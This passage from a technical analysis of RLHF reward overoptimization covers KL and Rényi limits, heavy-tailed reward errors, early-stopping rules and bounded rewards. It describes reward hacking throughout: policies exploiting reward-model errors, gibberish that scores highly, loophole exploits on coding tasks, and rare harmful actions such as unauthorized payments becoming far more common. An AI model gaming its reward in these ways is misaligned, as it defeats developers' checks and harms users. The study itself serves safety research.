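For a learned proxy, Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle $\theta$ from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or directly from expert judgments of the true reward. They don't work through an estimate for a language model. The angle belongs to a family of measures introduced in *STARC* (2023), which proves that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly. Without evidence about the proxy, the natural starting assumption is an angle near 90 degrees, because *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are close to perpendicular. At 90 degrees, the rule forbids any update that isn't exactly parallel to the proxy.

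The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, so it applies to language models with a maximum response length. If each complete response counts as one action, the polytope is a version of the triangle with a corner for every possible response. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses. Nearly all are gibberish, and the angle gives each the same weight as a sensible answer.

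This makes the threshold useless. Suppose training moves some probability from one response to another that scores one standard deviation higher. The proxy gain per unit of distance is 0.71 standard deviations, while $\|M_\tau R_1\|$ is the square root of $10^{47}$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ standard deviations. The rule would forbid this ordinary improvement unless $\theta$ were below about $10^{-22}$ degrees.

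Equal weighting can make the theorem too strict even with three responses. In the bank-fee example, the angle between proxy and true reward is 139 degrees because the polished wrong answer counts as much as each of the other two, although the reference model gave it only one time in a hundred. A validator using the theorem would have to reject every update, even though light training improved the true reward.

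### A version weighted by the reference model

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure a proxy's quality by its correlation $r$ with true reward on a base policy's behaviour. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference model, so each response counts in proportion to how often that model gives it. In the fee example, the correlation is 0.47. Laidlaw and colleagues found positive correlations in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and RLHF. In each setting, optimizing the proxy without restraint broke the correlation and left true reward below the base policy's.

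Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the correlation into a guarantee. Let $a$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations under the reference model. Distance is now the chi-squared divergence, which is $\chi^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - 1$ for a single prompt. Then

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; r\,a - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - a^2}$$

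where $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the standard deviation of true reward under the reference model. The right side is zero or more when

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{\chi^2}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{1-r^2}$$

A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so the right side is again $\sin\theta$. The test is still proxy gain per unit of distance, but developers can estimate this distance and angle by sampling. It guarantees only that true reward won't fall below the reference model's level, whereas Karwowski's rule stops training before true reward falls at all. In the fee example, true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 0.03 nats, but the condition holds until about 0.14.

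The guarantee covers only a short range of KL divergence, even for a good proxy. If proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference model and the policy is the KL-penalized optimum, the condition becomes $2K/(e^{2K}-1) \ge 1-r^2$, where $K$ is the KL divergence in nats.

| Correlation between proxy and true reward | Largest KL with a guarantee (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
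| 0.9 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 |

True reward in PPO experiments has often peaked at a KL divergence of tens of nats or more, so a developer who stopped training where the guarantee ends would usually give up most of the available improvement.

A validator could estimate $r$ by having people rate a sample of the reference model's responses, but the sample may miss the rare responses that matter, as it may when estimating $\sigma$ for the square-root bound. If it misses the polished wrong answer to the fee question, it leaves only the other two answers, on which the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly. The estimated correlation is then 1, and the rule never stops the run. If the trained policy gives a response that the reference model never gives, $\chi^2$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

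### Stopping when a held-out measure turns down

Most developers would instead score each checkpoint on something training doesn't optimize, such as fresh human ratings, and stop when the score falls. This simpler rule doesn't require $\theta$, but it can detect a fall only after it has happened.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated such a rule for a shared computing platform. It stops a run after two consecutive declines in a held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint. In the simulation, 60 per cent of the RLHF runs peaked partway and then lost 0.10 to 0.30 of their score, and the other runs improved to the end. The rule's accuracy depended on the noise in the scores:

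| Standard deviation of noise | Stops that were correct | Overoptimized runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.12 | 81% | 70% | 14% |

Stopping every run at 65 per cent of its planned length would have cut short about 65 per cent of the healthy ones. A rule based on the training loss levelling off caught only 38 per cent of the overoptimized runs, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too.

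These figures probably overstate how well the rule works. Zhang and colleagues used no real training runs, and their healthy runs kept improving, whereas some real ones level off. On a plateau, noise alone puts three successive scores in falling order one time in six, and a series of six scores contains such a sequence about half the time. Waiting for more declines reduces false alarms but adds delay. With a score every 15 per cent of the run, two declines take roughly 30 per cent of it, and a rule that required four almost never stopped a run before it ended.

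With human ratings, the delay comes mostly from the number of labels needed. To distinguish a 65 per cent win rate from a 62 per cent one at two standard errors, a developer needs about 2,000 comparisons per checkpoint. Near the peak, where the curve is flat, the differences between checkpoints can be smaller than these three points. Developers who save their checkpoints can go back to an earlier one, so the delay mainly wastes computing. But they still have to choose which one using the same noisy scores.

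Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate is itself a form of optimization. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest will overstate the true win rate by 3.7 points on average. With 1,000 checkpoints from many runs, the overstatement grows to about 6.5 points. Fresh labels on the chosen checkpoint correct this error, but not a bias in the measure itself, such as a judge that scores polished answers too highly. The choice will have favoured checkpoints that exploit the bias, and new labels from the same judge will share it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early stopping guided by a reward-hacking detector beat training with a KL penalty, but GPT-4 both identified the hacking and judged the final win rates. A validator should keep a separate set of human labels, preferably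 from different raters, and use it once, after the developers have chosen a checkpoint.

### Signals that come earlier

Training statistics are easy to collect, so developers would like to use them as warnings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. These signs include a steady fall in entropy (the variety of the policy's output) from about 0.4 toward 0.05, a collapse in the spread of rewards, and sudden jumps in KL divergence or update size. The guide advises setting a threshold for each sign before the run and acting as soon as the run crosses one. A validator can check whether the developers did so. But these signs come before a break in the training reward. In overoptimization, that reward keeps rising while true reward falls, so a run with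 no warnings could still be well past its peak in true reward.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict reward hacking before a run starts. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's attempts exploit a loophole. Their simulator tracks, for each problem, the probability that an attempt is correct, a hack or something else, and learns from real runs how training changes those probabilities. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes. The median error was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe.

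A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset, so testing the starting model isn't enough to set a stopping step. Because onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe, Deng and colleagues predict a distribution of onset times, and its 20th percentile gives a more cautious limit than the median. The method works only for hacks that a detector can recognize, on problems drawn from the same pool as the earlier runs. The threshold they tested, where half of all attempts are hacks, is far beyond what a validator could accept, so a stopping rule would need a much lower one.

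## Why does a KL limit fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed?

Every guarantee for a KL budget or a stopping rule depends on how wrong the proxy can be. The square-root bound, for example, requires extreme errors to be about as rare as they are in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error is heavy-tailed, any KL budget above zero, however small, allows policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward whose true reward is no better than the reference model's.

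### What makes an error heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into two parts:

$$r = V + X$$

Here $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, which is large when the reward model overrates a response. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every $s > 0$,

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\, P(X > x) = \infty$$

In other words, the chance of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential.

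Suppose that under the reference model the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for every $t \geq 1$. This is a Pareto distribution with an average error of 2. One response in 100 has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. A standard normal error would exceed 10 about once in $10^{23}$ responses.

A language model with a maximum response length has a finite number of possible responses, so its reward has an upper limit and cannot, strictly speaking, be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

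### Large proxy gains at almost no KL

Take the Pareto error and a policy that makes all responses with an error above $t$ more likely by the same factor, so that their combined probability rises from $q = 1/t^2$ to $a = 5/t$. It makes all other responses slightly less likely. The KL divergence is then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = a \ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

Errors above $t$ average $2t$ in this distribution. Giving responses with errors this large a total probability of $a = 5/t$ adds about $(5/t) \times 2t$, or 10, to the average error, whatever $t$ is. The KL cost, roughly $a\ln(a/q)$, falls toward zero as $t$ grows, because $a$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ while $\ln(a/q)$, which equals $\ln(5t)$, grows very slowly.

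| Threshold $t$ | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average error | Most that a standard normal error could rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.26 | 9.9 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 | 0.0376 | 10.0 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 1 in 200,000 | 0.00007 | 10.0 | 0.012 |

The last column is the square-root bound with $\sigma = 1$. A policy in the bottom row behaves like the reference model in all but 1 in 200,000 responses, but its average proxy reward is 10 points higher. Raising the chance of a proxy reward above one million to 1 in 2,000 adds about 1,000 points to the average and requires a KL divergence of 0.0095 nats.

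Theorem 1 in *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean can be reweighted to reach any target mean within any KL budget above zero. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, and each token just adds to that text, so developers could in principle turn any reweighting of complete responses into a token-by-token policy.

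The average true reward hardly changes, because by Theorem 2 a KL divergence close to zero barely changes the average of a light-tailed quantity. If the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its average can rise by at most 0.27 for the policy in the middle row and 0.012 for the policy in the bottom row. Nearly all of the 10-point gain is therefore error. When errors are heavy-tailed, a large proxy gain at a tiny KL divergence could be entirely spurious, though a validator might mistake it for an efficient improvement.

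A KL penalty has the same weakness as a cap. At $\beta = 100$, a gain of 10 incurs a penalty of 3.76 points for the policy in the middle row and less than 0.01 for the one in the bottom row. The formula for the penalized optimum also fails, because $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, is infinite for every $\beta$. The objective then has no maximum, however large a penalty the developers choose.

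### The favourable case, and how much it assumes

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true reward of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, provided that the true reward has no upper limit and that the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other.

Independence does much of the work. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$, so the policy favours good responses exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy and the same $\beta$. The errors only waste KL. If both parts are normal, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $s$, the gain in true reward at a budget of $K$ is

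$$\sigma\sqrt{2K} \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

With equal standard deviations, the policy gets 71 per cent of what a perfect proxy would have given it.

The theorem is stated for every light-tailed error, but it holds only if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential. Suppose the error is exponential with a mean of 1 and the true reward is standard normal. At any $\beta$ above 1, the true reward rises by less than 1. At a $\beta$ of 1 or below, $Z$ is infinite and the objective has no maximum, just as with a heavy tail. A KL budget still limits how much an exponential error can rise, though less tightly. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), that limit grows in proportion to the KL divergence rather than its square root. At 10 nats, a standard normal error can rise by 4.5 and an exponential one by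 about 12.6.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence, and that intuitive ways of weakening the assumption make the result false. In their counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores a response exactly right if its true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds zero-mean normal noise with a variance of 4 if it is inside. The score is therefore unbiased at every level of true reward, and no tail is heavy. If developers keep only responses that score above 1, the average true reward is 0.74. If they raise the threshold to 3, the average falls to 0.34, because most of the responses that pass are mediocre ones with large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because responses near the top of the noisy range need the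 least noise to pass, but either way the average true reward no longer grows without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what dependence does in two cases. When the true reward and the error are jointly normal, the average true reward above a high threshold $m$ is about

$$\frac{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Cov}(V,X)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X) + 2\,\text{Cov}(V,X)}\; m$$

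As the proxy reward rises, the true reward also rises on average if it varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, the true reward can fall. For example, if the error's standard deviation is twice the true reward's and the correlation between the two is −0.75, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point on average. Optimizing against a reward model that mostly overrates bad answers can therefore lower the true reward even when the errors are normally distributed.

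Their second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest. The true reward averages 1 and can't go below 0. For one choice of parameters, the error has exactly the $1/t^2$ tail of the Pareto example, and the true reward averages about 0.0001 among responses that score above 100. Selecting only these responses loses almost all of the value and takes 9.2 nats, since they are one in 10,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier proved that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful.

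A validator who shows that the reward errors are light-tailed has ruled out one way for a KL limit to fail, but overoptimization can still occur. Kwa and colleagues make this point about Gao's experiments, where the gold score fell even though the open reward models that Kwa's team tested look light-tailed. They think the score probably fell because the error and the true reward were not independent, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

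### Would training find these policies?

The theorems show that policies with low KL divergence and huge proxy rewards exist, but they don't show that training would reach them. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one family of high-performing policies among others. They think training is more likely to keep increasing both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward might increase too.

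The most extreme policies are hard to find because reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the policy has produced. In the Pareto example, 2 million responses drawn from the reference model would include, on average, about two with an error above 1,000, and the chance of any having an error above a million would be two in a million. But the policy that generates the responses changes during training. Training first favours mildly overrated responses, and if those share a feature with severely overrated ones, each update makes the severely overrated ones more likely to be sampled.

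Kwa and colleagues produced this failure in an experiment. They trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with PPO and treated a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often "the" appeared. An adaptive controller adjusted the KL penalty to steer the KL divergence toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed $10^9$. The researchers deliberately added the error and left rewards unclipped, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

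They also simulated best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training, with $n$ up to 65,536. They drew the true reward and the error independently. The true reward's standard deviation was twice the error's, except when the error's variance was infinite. With normal errors, true reward rose steadily with $n$. In five of the six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and began to decline around $n = 100$ to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 3.6 to 5.9 nats. With the most extreme error distribution, it never rose significantly.

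Kwa and colleagues are especially worried about a hard cap on KL. They consider a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severely. Under a cap, the policy can make its exploits more severe if it exploits less often or lets quality drop. Once most of the proxy reward comes from exploits, exploiting less often reduces that reward a lot, while lowering quality reduces it very little. They therefore expect quality to drop and the true reward to end up close to the reference model's. They argue this informally and do not prove it, but the argument applies directly to a developer who proposes a KL budget and optimizes hard within it.

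### Testing reward models for heavy tails

A reviewer could try to find out which case applies by looking at a reward model's scores. Kwa and colleagues did this for two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both performed reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model.

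A reviewer can judge a tail with a quantile plot, which compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal or exponential sample of the same size. A straight line indicates a match. On an exponential plot, a curve that flattens at the high end indicates a tail lighter than exponential, and one that keeps getting steeper indicates a heavy tail.

The Hill estimator puts a number on the tail. It uses the $k$ largest values and compares each with the next one down the list:

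$$H_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}$$

Here $x_{(1)}$ is the largest value, $x_{(2)}$ the second largest, and so on. If the tail follows a power law $1/t^a$, the estimate stays close to $1/a$ across a range of $k$, so the Pareto example would give about 0.5. An estimate that never levels off is no evidence of a power law.

| Reward model | Text it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
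| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Close to normal |
| Starling 7B | Written by Llama 7B-chat | Close to normal; exponential plot bends down; Hill estimate doesn't settle |
| Starling 7B | Random tokens | Heavier than normal; exponential plot fits either case; Hill estimate near 0.20 for the highest values, then fluctuates |

Kwa and colleagues conclude that both models are probably light-tailed. They give more weight to the text from Llama because it's closer to what a real reference model would write. They consider the last result ambiguous, because an outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. They read the Hill estimate for that result as consistent with a light tail, but a stable value of 0.20 would mean a heavy tail of $1/t^5$.

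The Hill estimator has two weaknesses for rewards. Its estimate changes if someone adds a constant to every score, even though a reward model's zero is usually arbitrary. It also detects only power-law tails. A lognormal error is heavy-tailed, so Theorem 1 applies to it, but its Hill estimate drifts toward zero as the sample grows, much as a normal error's would.

These tests also measure the scores, while the theorems concern the errors. This difference doesn't matter if the true reward is bounded, as human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 are, because subtracting a bounded quantity can't change whether a tail is heavy or light. If the true reward is unbounded, it could in principle cancel a heavy tail in the error and leave a light-tailed score, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

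### A search for high-scoring text

Because random samples rarely reach the far tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score highly. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama was extremely unlikely to produce that result, with a log-probability of about −1,340 nats.

A policy that gave this text 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of about 0.01 × (1,340 + ln 0.01), or 13.35 nats. Its average score would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.02571, which doesn't match its own factors.) For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could always give responses from the top one in 630,000 of Llama's output by score. The text from the search is therefore a poor use of a KL budget, and it isn't evidence of a heavy tail.

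The calculation suggests that a reviewer should look for overrated responses whose excess score is large compared with their improbability in nats, since only these can make a KL limit fail. Here the ratio was about 1.9 points to 1,340 nats. In the Pareto example, an error above a million has a probability of $10^{-12}$, which is only about 28 nats.

The search was limited, however. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences and that stronger methods might find higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) optimized against a leading reward model without a KL penalty. The gibberish they found scored 33.64 to 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers and −3.42 for random text. A KL limit might still exclude such gibberish for being too improbable, but the random sample did not show that these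 scores were possible.

### How far a sample can see

A sample of $n$ responses can reveal behaviour that occurs about once in $n$ responses or more often. Restricting the reference policy to a region of probability $q$ gives a KL divergence of $\ln(1/q)$, so the sample covers the tail to a depth of about $\ln n$ nats. Kwa's 16,000 texts reach 9.7 nats. PPO policies often exceed that, and reaching 20 nats would take 485 million texts.

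A small KL budget doesn't solve this problem, because the policy can still occasionally give responses that are very rare under the reference model. In the Pareto example, 0.0376 nats was enough for the policy to use responses that the reference model gives once in a million. A validator with 16,000 samples from the reference model would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing none of them, so every plot would probably look normal if the errors looked normal everywhere else.

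Extrapolating from the observed part of the tail doesn't help much, because severely overrated responses may have a different cause from ordinary errors, such as a pattern absent from the reward model's training data. Human ratings of the trained policy's own responses are better evidence, since optimization has already pushed those responses into the tail.

### Bounding the reward

If the true reward is bounded, developers can rule out heavy-tailed errors by limiting every response's proxy reward to a fixed range. A KL budget then limits how much the average error can rise. For example, if they cap the Pareto error at 100, a budget of 0.0376 nats allows the average error to rise by about 1.2, where before there was no limit, and a budget of 0.00007 nats allows a rise of about 0.03.

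A cap on reward has to apply to each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the *average* reward, which a policy can raise with a few extreme responses. Once the bounded function levels off, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the KL divergence, so nearly optimal policies end up close to the reference model with almost no gain in true reward.

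Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several ways of transforming a reward. Their preferred method subtracts the score of a reference response and applies a sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the results with the starting model.

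| Reward used in training | Win rate against starting model, adjusted for length | Score on MT-Bench, a conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference response | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The starting model scored 4.6 on MT-Bench, so training on the raw score made it much worse. Clipping the score did no better, probably because the clipping range depends on a running mean, so the ceiling rises as the policy's scores rise. A developer could truthfully describe this reward as clipped, so a reviewer has to check whether the limits are fixed.

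These results support bounded rewards in practice, but they don't test the heavy-tail theory. Fu and colleagues did not show that their raw scores had heavy tails, and they attribute most of the benefit to more stable training of the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict rewards. They also report that the sigmoid barely improved the best checkpoint's win rate. It mainly kept quality high for longer, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse even with raw scores, so the sigmoid was less useful there.

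Bounded rewards can still lead to overoptimization. In the bank-fee example, the raw scores of 0, 1 and 5 are bounded. With A as the reference response, the sigmoid turns them into 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. That greatly reduces the lead of C, the polished wrong answer, and true reward peaks at 0.47 at about 0.34 nats, instead of 0.31 at 0.03 nats. But C still has the highest score, so with enough optimization the policy gives it every time.

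Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a clipped reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. For a bank's payments assistant, a validator would want to know whether the worst real losses fall within the reward's range.

### Replacing KL with Rényi divergence

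The other remedy changes the measure of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a limit on the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

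As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is a function of the chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so a response that has become a million times as likely counts for much more. For the policies in the Pareto example, the difference is large:

| Threshold $t$ | KL | Order 1.5 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
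|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0376 | 0.59 | 3.26 | 5.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 0.02 | 3.26 | 9.32 |

The more extreme policy has the larger Rényi divergence at order 3, as a safety limit requires. At order 1.5, that policy's divergence still shrinks toward zero, so a limit of that order fails in the same way as a KL limit.

The order of a Rényi budget therefore has to suit the tail of the reward error. By Hölder's inequality, the budget limits the average error if the error's absolute value raised to the power $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ has a finite average under the reference model. For a tail of $1/t^k$ with $k > 1$, $\alpha$ must be greater than $k/(k-1)$. The Pareto example has $k = 2$, so it needs an order above 2. Order 2 is not enough, because a policy can spread its extra probability over many thresholds. At order 3, a budget of 0.0376 nats allows the average error to rise by at most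 0.58. A validator would have to know something about the tail before approving the order, so the problem of measuring the tail remains.

### What the Rényi theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues' own theorem assumes tails that are heavy but lighter than any power law, so it doesn't cover the Pareto example. It requires the reward's distance from its average under the reference model to be sub-Weibull, which means that the chance of exceeding $t$ falls at least as fast as

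$$2\exp\left(-(t/C)^\theta\right)$$

Here $C$ is a scale, and a $\theta$ below 1 allows heavy tails. For any policy, the theorem then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] \;\le\; C\left(2^{1/\theta}\left[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c_{\alpha,\theta}\right]^{1/\theta} + 2\right)$$

where $c_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on the order and the tail. The right side is finite, so no policy within a Rényi budget can earn unlimited proxy reward. The same argument applies to the error if the error has such a tail.

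The bound is too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. With $\theta = 0.5$ and order 2, even the smallest constants that the proof permits allow a rise of 335 times $C$ at zero divergence, where the policy is identical to the reference model. The theorem establishes that a limit exists, but a validator couldn't derive a budget from it.

The theorem has a companion for best-of-$n$. Best-of-$n$ is safer than KL-limited training in one respect, because choosing among $n$ draws can make a response at most $n$ times as likely. Best-of-1,000 therefore can't make a one-in-a-million response common. Under sub-Weibull tails, the average reward grows no faster than about $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. Under the Pareto tail, the largest of 1,000 errors averages about 56, which is serious but finite.

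### Experiments with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They used a reward model with half a billion parameters as the proxy and a larger one, not used in training, as the gold standard. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and measured both scores every 10 steps on 128 held-out prompts.

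To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power $\kappa$ of 6, 8 or 10 and kept the score's original sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. At $\kappa = 8$, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They don't claim that ordinary reward models are heavy-tailed.

With a KL penalty and these transformed rewards, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the proxy score generally kept increasing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and levelled off. It also levelled off in a second set of runs, which added heavy-tailed noise to the reward, but those runs tested only orders 2 and above, so they don't allow a direct comparison with KL. In a third experiment, the policy exploited a real weakness in a reward model. The score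 from a separate reward model rose and then fell with a KL penalty, but levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty coefficient at 1 for every order, which seriously weakens the comparison. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so for any given policy, the order-2 penalty is at least as large as the KL penalty, and often far larger. The Rényi runs may have been more stable partly because their penalty was stricter. To separate this effect from that of the divergence itself, the researchers would need KL runs with larger coefficients, matched to the Rényi runs on proxy reward or total drift.

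Zhang and colleagues report most of these results as curves, but they give some numbers for the transformed rewards. They measured tail weight by averaging $e^{tr}$ over the scores at $t = -0.4$. For the KL run at $\kappa = 8$, this average was $5.77 \times 10^6$, compared with 1.80 for the original scores. For the run at order 2, the transformed average was $8.34 \times 10^{13}$ times the original one. Reward hacking depends on extremely high scores, but a negative $t$ gives the most weight to the lowest ones, so these averages show only that the transformation created extremely low scores.

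A Rényi limit is also hard to check. In the Pareto example with $t$ at a million, the order-2 divergence of 3.26 nats comes entirely from responses that occur once in 200,000. A reviewer who sampled 1,000 of the policy's responses would have a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing none of these, and would then estimate a divergence of about zero. Zhang and colleagues estimated the divergence on 16 prompts at a time. A reviewer can confirm a fixed bound on each response's reward without sampling, by reading the training code.

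## How much bad behaviour fits inside a small KL budget?

When the reward has a fixed range, a KL budget limits how far the average error can rise. But some faults matter however rarely they occur. A bank's payments assistant should never send money without authorization, and a low average error doesn't make up for emptying a customer's account. If such a behaviour starts out rare enough, it can become thousands of times as common within even a small KL budget.

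### The bound for a single behaviour

Divide all possible responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Let $q$ be the reference model's probability of showing it and $a$ the policy's. Merging responses into groups can't increase the KL divergence, so every policy within a budget of $K$ satisfies

$$a \ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q} \;\le\; K$$

The largest $a$ that satisfies this is the highest rate the behaviour can reach. A policy reaches it by making every response with the behaviour $a/q$ times as likely and scaling down all the others by the same factor, so no tighter bound exists. If $q$ is one in a million and $a$ is 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln 95,000, or 1.09, and the second is −0.09, for a total of 1 nat.

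| KL budget (nats) | Highest rate if the reference rate is 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in a million | If 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer in the reference model lowers the highest possible rate only from 9.5 to 5.9 per cent at a KL budget of 1 nat. The bound implies that $a$ is at most $(K + \ln 2)/\ln(1/q)$, and the reduction is small because the logarithm grows slowly as $q$ shrinks.

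A KL budget limits proportional increases in common behaviours much more tightly than in rare ones. With a budget of 0.01 nats, a behaviour that the reference model shows half the time can rise to 57 per cent, an increase of about a seventh, while a one-in-a-million behaviour can become about 1,600 times as common. If the rare behaviour is making an unauthorized payment, a bank that handles a million requests a day could go from one such payment a day to about 1,600.

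These figures don't depend on the reward, but a bounded reward does affect which policies training favours. Suppose a coding task pays 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, and a rare exploit also passes. The KL-penalized optimum makes all passing responses more likely by the same factor. If the reference model passes 40 per cent of the time, that factor can't exceed 2.5, so an exploit that starts at one in a million stays below 2.5 in a million. If honest solutions are as rare as the exploit, enough optimization raises the exploit and the honest solutions to nearly half of all responses each.

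The danger is therefore greatest on prompts where the reference model seldom earns any reward. If a tenth of the prompts are this hard, an average budget of 1 nat allows up to 10 nats on each of them. That is enough to raise the probability of a behaviour on those prompts from one in a million to 76 per cent.

### Capping the probability ratio

Developers could instead limit how much more likely any response may become. Jessica Taylor proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that would do so even if it caused a crash.

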